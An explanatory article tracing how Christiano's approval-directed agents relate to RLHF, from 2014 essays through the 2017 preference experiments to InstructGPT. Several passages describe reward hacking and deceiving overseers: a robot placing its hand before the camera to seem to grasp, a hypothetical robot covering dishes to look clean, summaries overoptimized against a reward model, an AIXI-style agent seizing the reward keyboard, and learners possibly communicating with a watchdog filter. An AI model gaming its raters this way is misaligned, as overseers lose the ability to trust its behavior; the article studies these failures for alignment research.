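# The influence of approval-directed agents on reinforcement learning from human feedback

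## Approval-directed agents and the plan to train them, 2014 to 2016

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to behave in ways that people judge favorably. In its usual form, people compare or rate samples of the system's behavior, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Training then pushes the system toward behavior that the reward model scores highly.

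In December 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, AI systems that choose each action by how highly a human overseer would rate it and pursue no goal of their own. He later led the 2017 paper that brought RLHF to deep learning, then worked on extending it to language models at OpenAI. The two ideas are similar in that both use human judgments of behavior where a designer would otherwise have to write down a goal. It is less clear how much of the earlier idea RLHF keeps, since that depends on what exactly people rate and how far ahead training teaches the system to look for good ratings.

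### Rewards, episodes and discounting

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step, the system observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The system's policy maps states to actions, and training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a game of chess.

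How long after? A discount factor, written γ and set somewhere from 0 to 1, settles that. The algorithm credits the action at step *t* with

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

and so on to the end of the episode, where *r* is the reward at each step. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 at once and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing at once but leads to a reward of 2 on the next step. With γ = 0.9 the second action is worth 1.8, and training favors it. With γ = 0 it is worth nothing, and training favors the first. Training each action only on its own immediate reward, the case γ = 0, is myopic optimization. A chess program that earned its only reward at checkmate would learn nothing about openings this way, which is why designers usually set γ much higher. Giving something up now for more later is a large part of what reinforcement learning is good at.

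Reinforcement learning is risky partly because a policy can earn a high reward through behavior that its designers would not want if they understood it, a failure known as reward hacking. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of an agent that exploits a bug in its simulator, and describes the general problem as how to build agents that act as their users intend. Most work on that problem in 2014 assumed that the agent would have a goal and focused on getting the goal right, but Christiano questioned that assumption.

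### Hugh rates, Arthur acts

Christiano posted *Approval directed agents* on 1 December 2014. The essay concerns a human called Hugh, the overseer, and an AI agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,V(a, s_t)\,]$$

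Here *s* is the present state and *V* is Hugh's considered approval, the rating from 0 to 1 that he would settle on after long thought. The formula uses an expectation because Arthur is uncertain what Hugh would say. Christiano suggests that if Arthur could answer questions in plain language, one could ask it what Hugh's answer would be if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide how good the action was.

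A goal-directed agent chooses actions for the outcomes they bring about. In the reinforcement learning version, it maximizes the discounted sum:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t, a\,]$$

Arthur's formula has no terms for later ratings, so Arthur never takes an action because it will lead to a situation in which high ratings are easy to get. In reinforcement learning, this is myopic optimization with considered approval as the reward.

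Arthur still takes long-term consequences into account, but through Hugh's judgment. Christiano tells Hugh to give the higher rating to whichever action he expects to have better consequences. A chess move that sacrifices a queen can therefore get a high rating immediately if Hugh understands its purpose.

Hugh has to rate actions carefully. Christiano imagines Arthur at a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh can fix this by approving of the crossing only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. He can also make the ratings reflect the stakes. If waiting at a safe bridge earned 0.999, waiting would have an expected rating of about 0.999, higher than the 0.99 for driving.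 Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both.

### What the design was supposed to buy

Christiano argues for approval-directed agents partly as a way to avoid lock-in. An AI with a slightly wrong goal might never correct it, because doing so would not serve the goal it already has. An approval-directed agent makes few commitments in advance. When something unforeseen comes up, it does what its overseer would most approve of then, which can include changing its own reasoning or even its overseer.

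Christiano developed the point a year later in *Abstract approval-direction* (dated 28 November 2015 by Taylor and colleagues, 2016). A designer who writes down a utility function has to settle how the agent should weigh tiny probabilities, what it should believe before seeing evidence, and which theory of rational choice it should follow, and mistakes in these decisions could be permanent. A bad theory of choice does less damage if the agent maximizes approval of its actions, because people would disapprove of acting on the theory's repugnant conclusions. Christiano applied the same reasoning to an agent that has firm instructions to turn off but believes it could do more good by running. The agent shuts down if its user would rate shutting down highly.

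The other main advantage is that specification errors should do only mild harm. If Hugh were apathetic and rated everything superficially, Arthur would behave "lackadaisically", in Christiano's word, and Hugh would soon notice. A misspecified goal, by contrast, can give a capable agent a reason to hide the mistake. The example is a favorable one, though, because apathy makes ratings sloppy without necessarily biasing them in a consistent direction. A capable agent could learn and exploit a consistent bias. Christiano sees this danger too, and his answer concerns how Arthur works internally.

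### The weaker of two abilities

The main drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the quality of the decisions is limited by the weaker of the two. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think are good rather than the best moves, so Arthur's skill is wasted if Hugh is a poor player.

Christiano first replies that the Hugh in the formula is much more capable than the real Hugh. The ratings are mostly hypothetical, so Hugh can think about each decision for far longer than he could if he were making it himself, with the help of powerful computers, assistants and hindsight. He can also judge smaller decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program examines, instead of its final move. A system that makes billions of such choices a second, each of which seems sensible to Hugh, could be much smarter than Hugh.

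The most important reply for later work is to strengthen the overseer and the agent together. A simple Arthur can advise Hugh on his ratings or oversee a more powerful successor. Each step then needs an overseer only somewhat better than the last. The initial overseers have to approve of the scaling-up and be able to recognize improvements.

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano gives a reason to think this is feasible. A person might need to become wiser than anyone has ever been to judge a whole possible future, but they need to know only what the AI knows to judge an action well enough to guide it. Suppose the AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer doesn't need to find out where the diamond is, only which box is more likely to hold it given the AI's evidence. This is a good argument for evaluating actions rather than futures, but it relies on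 the major assumption that a human with AI assistants can learn everything relevant that the AI knows. Christiano treats whether that is possible as an open question.

### Predicting approval without courting it

For most actions, Hugh never makes the judgment called considered approval, so his recorded ratings serve as evidence of what it would be. In the version of the 2014 proposal that learns from examples, Hugh may rate any action at any time, and Arthur uses these ratings to predict the ones Hugh hasn't entered. At each moment, Arthur takes the action that currently has the highest predicted approval.

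Christiano contrasts this with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes its total future reward. If a person types in the rewards, a sufficiently clever AIXI has reason to take control of the typing. Arthur would also learn that approval means whatever Hugh enters, but Christiano expects it not to try to manipulate the entries. Arthur considers only how Hugh would rate the current action, and Hugh would rate seizing the keyboard badly, even though it might raise the ratings of later actions.

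This protection is incomplete. Christiano points out that the rating Hugh enters later depends on what Arthur does now, so an action that causes its own high rating could still look attractive to Arthur. Christiano would not use this version where the stakes were high.

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes a related form of supervision. Before each decision that needs human judgment, the system flips a heavily biased coin. If the coin lands heads, with a probability of perhaps 0.001%, the system consults a human. Either way, it acts on its prediction of what the human would say if consulted. One person can then oversee many machines and spend hours on a decision that took a machine a second. In *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on risks from advanced technology, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 to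 Christiano for studying this approach. The research took place much earlier than the listing, and Christiano's blog already credited the institute's support by early 2016.

Even an agent that ignores future ratings might have internal goals. To predict Hugh, Arthur has to decide which calculations to run, and it might choose them because they help it predict accurately. Christiano wanted these internal decisions to be approval-directed as well, so that Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. His reason was that apathy did not address consistent error. Hugh may give a high rating to an action he misunderstands, and an agent that searches for whatever maximizes his approval may find that action. If Hugh's approval also governs the search, the agent does not look for his mistakes, because he would not approve of looking for them.

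Not every internal decision can be approval-directed. A program moves data between registers because that is its next instruction, and if it had to consult a model of Hugh first, running that model would also require moving data. Christiano accepted that simple heuristics must take over at some level. He said the most important question for follow-up research was probably whether one could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without internal goals.

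In 2014 Christiano also doubted that approval-directed agents could be built by black-box search, in which engineers test candidate agents and select the ones that behave well. Engineers would have little control over what happens inside the agents, and an agent that earned approval in the tests might not seek it elsewhere. There would also be little data on approval to select with. Modern deep learning is close to this kind of search, since gradient descent adjusts millions of internal numbers until the outputs score well, so these doubts would have made RLHF look like a poor place to try the idea. But in a note added to the essay, apparently before the end of 2016, Christiano wrote that powerful black-box search or gradient descent could probably produce approval-directed agents after all, and that his main priority had become handling this case or finding out exactly what stood in the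 way.

### A procedure to write as code

Not long after the first essay, in *Recent AI safety work*, Christiano announced that he was writing up a concrete architecture. The fullest version is *Concrete approval-directed agents*. Its original date is uncertain, and 2015 or 2016 is as close as the evidence allows. It takes for granted a powerful algorithm for reinforcement learning and uses two learners, A and B. A proposes actions and B looks for bad ones. Each time the system needs to act, it goes through these steps:

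1. The system asks A for an action. About 99% of the time it simply takes that action and moves on.
2. In the remaining cases it asks B whether to challenge the proposal. If B declines, the system takes the action and B receives a payoff of 0.
3. If B challenges, the system calls in a human operator to judge both the proposal and the challenge.
4. The operator may start up any number of further approval-directed agents to help. These assistants follow the same procedure, except that they never skip the opportunity for a challenge.
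5. The operator gives A a payoff of +1 or −1 according to whether the proposal seems good, and B a payoff of +1 or −1 according to whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system discards the proposal without acting on it and asks A for a new one.

Christiano describes the operator's score in general terms, as a number from −1 to 1. He trains the learners to pick individual outputs that would score highly if someone reviewed them. A has no information about which proposals will be reviewed, so its best policy is to treat each one as if it might be. It also gains nothing by setting up favorable reviews later, because each output is scored separately. The formula is the same as Arthur's, except that a real operator and real assistants replace Hugh's hypothetical reflection.

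In the sixth step, the operator scores a proposal that never takes effect, so A cannot earn a good score through the action's effects on the world, including any on the operator. A can still influence the operator through the proposal itself. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano concedes that training on ratings favors actions that distort a person's judgment merely by being displayed, and that some safety researchers consider this problem fatal. His main defense is the fourth step, in which assistants help the operator find faults. An earlier draft also passed the learners' outputs through a less intelligent filter, the "watchdog." He dropped it after realizing that the learners might communicate with the filter, and remarked that this could be a bad omen.

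For the scheme to succeed, AI systems must be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them. The operator, with her assistants' help, must be able to evaluate those explanations as if she were as smart as the assistants, and the learners must not find bad proposals that withstand criticism. None of these conditions was established. Christiano illustrates the difficulty with a drone, since training it to fly well is much easier than training it to explain to a person why a particular motor command suits a particular moment.

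He stressed that the proposal amounted to "some code we could literally write today," which he considered unusual among schemes meant to keep working as AI grew more capable. He expected the code to perform poorly, and thought that making it useful might leave nothing of the original design.

### Learning to predict the ratings

One obstacle was that a learner may need a vast number of scored examples, while a careful operator with a team of assistants produces few. Two posts from around the end of 2015 address how to get more out of human judgments, and together they describe most of the RLHF method.

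In "Efficient feedback" Christiano proposed training an evaluator to predict human ratings and, in parallel, using it to train the system. The index of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists the post between others from September and November 2015, so autumn 2015 is a reasonable guess for its date, although the index is only roughly chronological. The evaluator, which researchers now call a reward model, provides the many ratings that people don't have time to give.

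The same index lists *Optimizing with comparisons*, which very likely dates from before 2 February 2016, when Christiano last edited the index. The post discusses what form the rater's judgments should take. When Christiano imagined himself as the rater, he found it hard to score an action from 0 to 1, because how good a mediocre answer is depends on what else the system could have done. To reward small improvements, the scores must be sensitive to slight differences in quality and also consistent from one judgment to the next. People struggle to manage both, and any noise in the scores becomes noise in the training.

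Comparing two options is easier than scoring each one separately. Christiano writes the comparison as a function *C*(*a*, *a′*) from −1 to 1, positive when the first option is better and negative when the second is. To train with it, one draws two outputs from the current system, compares them, and adjusts the system so that the first would do better against the second. Knowing which option is better, without knowing by how much, is enough for most of the uses he had in mind.

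If every option has some underlying value *V*, the comparison is the difference *C*(*a*, *a′*) = *V*(*a*) − *V*(*a′*), and training on comparisons gives the same result as maximizing *V*. But a human rater may prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, in which case no answer is best. Christiano's solution is to treat the comparison as the payoff in a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and the same learner can play both sides. If training converges, it converges to the game's equilibrium, a mixture of options that no single alternative reliably beats.

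Christiano then combined the comparisons with the learned evaluator. He proposed training a function to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, and using that predictor to train the system that produces the outputs. He thought this was far more promising than predicting individual scores, especially early in training, when all the outputs would be bad and their absolute scores would barely differ. He called it the most important application of the idea. The 2017 algorithm uses the same basic method.

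RLHF's use of a reward model is therefore consistent with approval-direction. In the 2014 procedure, Arthur has no direct access to Hugh's considered approval, so he begins by estimating what Hugh would say. A network trained on human judgments is one way to make that estimate. Moving the estimate from the agent to a separate network changes the engineering but keeps the overseer's judgment of behavior as the standard. RLHF could still depart from approval-direction through its data, if quick comparisons replace judgments that Hugh would have taken hours to make, or through γ, if the policy learns to choose actions now for the scores the reward model will give later.

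<!-- Note to editor: the researcher's note on S6 ("Efficient feedback") leaves its use subject to your confirmation, and none was given. This section therefore draws nothing from that page: its one-sentence description of the post comes from your brief, and the dating from the blog index. If you clear S6, that paragraph can be expanded. -->

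## The 2017 experiments with human preferences

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without showing them a reward function. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model. Christiano's leading role doesn't by itself show that the method grew out of approval-direction.

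### Christiano's account and the paper's references

The best evidence that it did is Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), which lists views about AI alignment that he had held since 2015. One is that in the simplest plausible strategies, people, perhaps with help from AI systems, rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and developers train the model to produce actions that score highly. This is close to what Christiano told Hugh to do in 2014. He contrasts it with trying to write down a human utility function, a contrast he had also drawn in *Abstract approval-direction*.

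Christiano dates his first post on the topic to 2015. *Efficient feedback* is the most likely candidate, judging by its subject and probable date. In that post he proposed the learned evaluator and wrote that the cost of human feedback was already holding up experiments on AI control.

According to Christiano, most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. His more ambitious schemes needed the same expensive feedback. In one of these, iterated amplification, a person working with AI assistants supplies the judgments that train a stronger system, which then assists the person in the next round. This continues the 2014 plan to strengthen Hugh and Arthur together. When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he took on RLHF partly to make such work possible,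 and he hoped to have a prototype of amplification by about the end of 2018. He had considered using a program to simulate the human feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real people would be more persuasive.

A researcher may misremember his own motives, but posts Christiano wrote before the experiments support his recollection. Together, the posts and his recollection are good evidence that approval-direction explains why he worked on this problem. They provide much less evidence about where the algorithm came from.

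The paper's reference list contains no post on approval-direction. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, and that their feedback method closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. Akrour's group had people compare whole runs of behavior and learned rewards from hand-coded features. Wilson's group used comparisons of shorter segments but tested the method only on simulated feedback. The missing citations are weak evidence against an influence from approval-direction, since conference papers often leave out blog posts. The acknowledged sources are stronger evidence, because they cover the two main parts of the method and the 2012 papers came out two years before Christiano's first essay.

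An even older method resembles approval-direction more than the 2017 algorithm does. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had a human trainer reward an agent for its actions, fitted a model to those rewards, and had the agent take whichever action the model predicted would earn the most. A Tetris player trained this way cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) gives the rule as

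$$a_t = \arg\max_a H(s_t, a)$$

where *H* is the human feedback that the agent expects. This is Arthur's formula with recorded feedback in place of considered approval. The agent needs no planning of its own because TAMER assumes that the trainer has already taken the long term into account. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the original TAMER as the case γ = 0, and reports that Knox and Stone went on to build a version with γ close to 1, which seeks the largest total of human reward over time. Researchers had thus tried both settings before the 2017 team chose a high γ.

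A longer version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* also presents the method as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework from a rival tradition in which a human and a robot play a game together to maximize the human's reward function. On that description, the agent is goal-directed and learns its goal from the human's comparisons.

Christiano doesn't think RLHF depended on him. In the discussion under his 2023 essay, he wrote that it "was definitely going to be done sooner or later" and that doing it early let people start sooner on the next problem. One commenter objected that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the only other lab with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. That is a reasonable point about timing, but the basic approach was in print by 2012, and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human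 Preferences" (2017) describes its main contribution as scaling it up. Christiano is therefore probably right that someone else would have done it. If so, approval-direction affected the timing and purpose of the work more than the method.

### How the algorithm learns from comparisons

The system consists of two neural networks, the policy and the reward model, written r̂. Three processes run at the same time:

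1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the rewards that r̂ predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of clips from this behavior and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip, declares a tie or says that she can't compare them.
3. Supervised learning adjusts r̂ to fit the comparisons that people have made so far.

The first process sends new behavior to the second, the second sends comparisons to the third, and the third sends an updated r̂ back to the first. The person therefore keeps judging the policy's current behavior, including anything it has newly learned to do.

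People compare whole clips, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step. To get from one to the other, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. It treats the quality of a clip as the sum of the predicted rewards at each of its steps. The probability that a person prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ² is then

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

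where *o* is what the agent observes and *a* is what it does. Only the difference between the two sums matters. If they are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the first is larger by 1, it is about 73%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other.

Training adjusts r̂ to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, and the team discarded pairs that people couldn't compare. People sometimes misclick or misjudge even when one clip is obviously better, so the team assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. With that correction, the model never gives either clip more than a 95% chance of being chosen.

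Christiano's *Optimizing with comparisons* allowed for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The 2017 algorithm can't represent these because it uses the Bradley-Terry model to convert comparisons into scores. Each clip has one total score, and the clip with the higher total is always more likely to be chosen.

To save people's time, the team also trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This was a crude way to choose pairs, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing them at random.

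### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

In most of the experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared clips lasting 1 to 2 seconds. A typical comparison took them 3 to 5 seconds. The team wanted the agent to get information about the task only from these comparisons, so they blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also stopped signaling the end of an episode when a robot fell over or a player died, because the signal would have revealed what counted as failure.

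Eight of the tasks involved simulated robots, most of which had to move, balance or reach for something. With 700 human comparisons, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The team also tested the method with comparisons from a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. On a walking task called Ant, agents trained on human comparisons did better than those trained on the program's, apparently because the team had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

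The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. Agents learned a good deal on most of the games, but usually a little less than from the same number of comparisons made by the program. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat the one trained with the same learning algorithm on the true reward. A car that moves at random rarely passes another, so the game's score gives a beginner little to learn from, but people gave credit for any progress towards passing. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

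All of these tasks had a reward function that the team could have used. To test the method on a task without one, team members taught a one-legged robot to do backflips. With 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour, the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. Team members also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly.

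The low cost of training mattered most for Christiano's purposes. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. The longer version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* estimates that an Atari run used about $25 of computing and $36 of labor at the US minimum wage. The objection that human evaluations are too expensive to train on therefore fails, at least for tasks that an untrained person can judge in a few seconds. The experiments didn't attempt to use considered approval, which would cost far more.

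### What happened when the team changed the feedback

The team also ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to see what it contributes. In one, they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, so the reward model learned from the clumsy behavior of an untrained policy but had to score the very different behavior of a trained one. In Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of what makes for good play, and the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

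This result favors collecting feedback throughout training, as in the 2014 proposal. Once the comparisons stop, the reward model is a fixed goal, and even small errors in it go uncorrected. Christiano had argued against fixed goals for much the same reason. In the full method, a person who sees an endless rally can prefer a clip in which the agent wins a point, and the reward model changes accordingly.

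Another ablation, run only on the robotics tasks, replaced the clips with single frames. This variant, the closest to approving one action at a time, did much worse with the same number of comparisons. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, though less per frame. Longer clips also used raters' time efficiently, because raters needed a while to understand even a very short clip.

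The single-frame ablation is not evidence against approval-directed agents. Its published results come from the program, which compared the true reward at one instant. That reward is a poor guide to whether a robot's last movement was wise. The program did not try to judge that, whereas Hugh would consider where the movement was leading. The ablation does show that quick judgments of isolated moments carry little information, so training on single actions requires many more judgments or much better ones.

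### Rewards from later steps

OpenAI describes the reward model's output as a prediction of how much a human evaluator would "approve" of the agent's current behavior. If the agents had chosen the action with the highest prediction, they would have been approval-directed in nearly the 2014 sense, except that the human judgments were quick rather than considered. Instead, each agent learned to maximize the discounted sum of the predictions over many steps. The discount factor was 0.995 for the robots and 0.99 for the Atari games. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. A hundred steps of an Atari game last nearly seven seconds, about four times as long as the clips people judged.

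The instructions to the contractors made a long horizon almost unavoidable. Contractors were to "select the one in which better things happen" and to consider only events that they saw in the clip. For the Atari games, they were also to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Hugh would approve of a queen sacrifice that wins the game, but a contractor who followed these instructions would mark it down, because the clip shows only the loss of a queen. An agent trained on such ratings has to look ahead for itself, and it learns to do so through a high γ. TAMER could use γ = 0 because the trainer did the looking ahead.

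A high γ also gives the agent a reason to act now in ways that bring good ratings later. Christiano and colleagues mention cleaning a table as a task for which it is hard to write a reward function. In an invented version of that task, a robot has two steps to deal with a table of dirty dishes, and a person rates each step from what the camera shows. If the robot clears the dishes properly, it earns 0.6 for each step. If it throws a cloth over them, it earns only 0.3 for the first step, because the person can see that this is a poor way to clear a table, but 1.0 for the second, because the table now looks clean.

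| γ | Clearing the dishes: 0.6 + 0.6γ | Covering the dishes: 0.3 + 1.0γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 1.19 | 1.29 |

If the robot maximizes the rating for each step separately, it clears the table, since 0.6 is more than 0.3. If it maximizes the discounted sum of ratings, it covers the dishes as soon as γ exceeds 0.75, and both of the 2017 settings are well above that. The person disapproved when the robot used the cloth, but the high rating for the second step outweighed her disapproval. The rule about ignoring how the agent got into its situation makes this worse, because a rater who follows it can't lower the second rating to penalize the robot for using the cloth.

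However, setting γ to 0 can also rule out useful plans. Suppose the robot could first fetch a tray, which earns 0.3 because no dishes leave the table, and then carry everything off at once for 1.0. These rewards are the same as for the cloth, so a robot judged step by step never fetches the tray. To get the tray without the cloth, the person must rate the first step by what it leads to. The Enduro raters did something like this when they gave credit for progress towards passing a car, but doing so for harder tasks requires an overseer who understands the plan.

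Setting γ = 0 also doesn't help when the overseer is fooled right away. OpenAI reports that one robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. That pose looks good as soon as the robot adopts it, so an agent that maximized only its immediate rating could have learned the same behavior. The team addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the human to judge depth.

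## Summarization and InstructGPT: judging one response at a time

The 2017 agents learned to choose actions that would lead to good ratings many steps later. When OpenAI applied the method to language models, each episode became a single response to a prompt, which received one score. This change brought RLHF closer to Christiano's 2014 proposal than it had been with robots and Atari games. Christiano is a co-author of all four OpenAI papers discussed here.

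### From copied sentences to InstructGPT

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. Labelers saw four possible responses to a prompt and picked the best. Just 5,000 of these choices were enough to train the model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's more than 85% of the time.

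Summarization went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, skipping irrelevant openings. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, which worried the researchers. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and a copied sentence is very quick to check. They concluded that the labelers had been judging something other than the quality the model was supposed to learn.

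Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore put much more effort into the labelers. The researchers trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often the labelers agreed with them, which was 77% of the time. The data came from about 123,000 Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. Labelers made 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries, and the team trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the Reddit writers' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the writers. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 65%, even after correcting for its longer summaries.

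In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) moved from one task to almost anything that OpenAI's customers might ask for. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairs, so the reward model had between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons to learn from. The resulting InstructGPT models had 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the largest to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3.

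### A score minus a penalty for drifting

Both the summarization models and InstructGPT learned to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response and *r* is the reward model's score. π is the policy in training, and π₀ is the model it started from, which had learned by imitation. If π is as likely as π₀ to produce a response, the logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. If π is 100 times as likely to produce it, the penalty is 4.6β. InstructGPT's full objective also has a term, weighted by γ, that keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. This γ is unrelated to the discount factor.

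The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what the labelers compared. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model, weakening the penalty each time, and asked labelers to compare the results with the Reddit writers' summaries. The summaries improved at first but got worse with more optimization, even though the reward model predicted that people would like them more. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

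This is reward hacking. The errors were in the predicted approval, so a labeler who saw the bad summaries could still recognize them as bad. Christiano had wanted an agent that doesn't search for mistakes in its ratings, whereas the drift penalty only limits how far the search goes.

The penalty did not come from approval-direction. Ziegler and colleagues took it from work by Jaques and colleagues on generating music and dialogue. It also makes the trained model differ from Arthur, who always takes the action with the highest expected rating. Under the penalty, the best possible policy is

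$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and one scores a point higher. The ideal policy gives the higher-scoring response 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. The policy is therefore close to Arthur when β is small and close to an imitator when β is large.

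### One response, one rating

Ouyang and colleagues describe their training as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, where a player pulls a lever, gets a payout and is finished. In each InstructGPT episode, the system draws a customer's prompt at random, the model responds, the reward model scores the response and the episode ends. The model can't steer towards an easier prompt, because its response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The robot that threw a cloth over the dirty dishes benefited only from the rating of its second step, but an InstructGPT episode has only one step. If the prompt is the situation and the response is the action, the model is learning to do what Arthur does, apart from the drift penalty.

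OpenAI's labelers scored responses that nobody was going to act on. This also resembles the procedure in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, where the operator scores proposals that the system then discards.

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The training algorithm treats each token as a step, and the reward model gives a score only after the last one. Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. both set γ = 1 across tokens, so the final score counts as much for the first token as for the last. If tokens are the actions, this training is not myopic at all.

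For text, though, it makes more sense to judge the whole response. A model might learn to open with a false claim because it makes the rest more persuasive, but the labeler also reads the opening and can mark down the whole response for it. The person watching the robot couldn't do this, because she rated the second step from a picture of a tidy table. The argument depends on the response being only text that the rater reads in full, and would be much weaker if the model could change something in the world while writing the response.

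### Reading the score as an advantage

A chat model's responses are not really separate bandit problems, because each answer affects what the user writes next. If the reward model's score is a reward in the usual sense, the model should maximize the total over the whole conversation. Training each response only on its own score amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0 between turns. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) say this choice is unexplained and offer an interpretation that would justify it. Knox and Stone, who had built TAMER 15 years earlier, both worked on the paper.

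The paper's argument concerns the 2017 algorithm's assumption that people compare two clips by adding up the reward in each. In one of its examples, an agent loses a point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Two clips each show two steps, so each contains a reward of −2. In one clip the agent follows the best route, and in the other it ends up four points worse off than it needed to be. If the assumption were right, people would be indifferent between the clips, but most would surely prefer the one with the better route.

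They would be judging the quality of the decisions, which reinforcement learning measures with the advantage:

$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

*V\** is the total reward the agent can still collect from situation *s* if it acts perfectly from then on. *Q\** is the total if it first takes action *a* and acts perfectly afterwards. The advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. A queen sacrifice that wins the game has an advantage of 0 even though the player only loses material in the next few moves.

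If people compare clips by their total advantage, the formula for their choices keeps the same form, with advantage in place of reward. The same comparisons and the same code then produce the same network, but its output approximates the advantage. To act well, the agent needs only to choose the highest value at each step:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a A^*(s_t, a)$$

This is Arthur's formula with the advantage as the rating. Looking further ahead adds nothing, because the best action in every situation has an advantage of 0. So the best possible sum of later advantages is also 0, for any γ.

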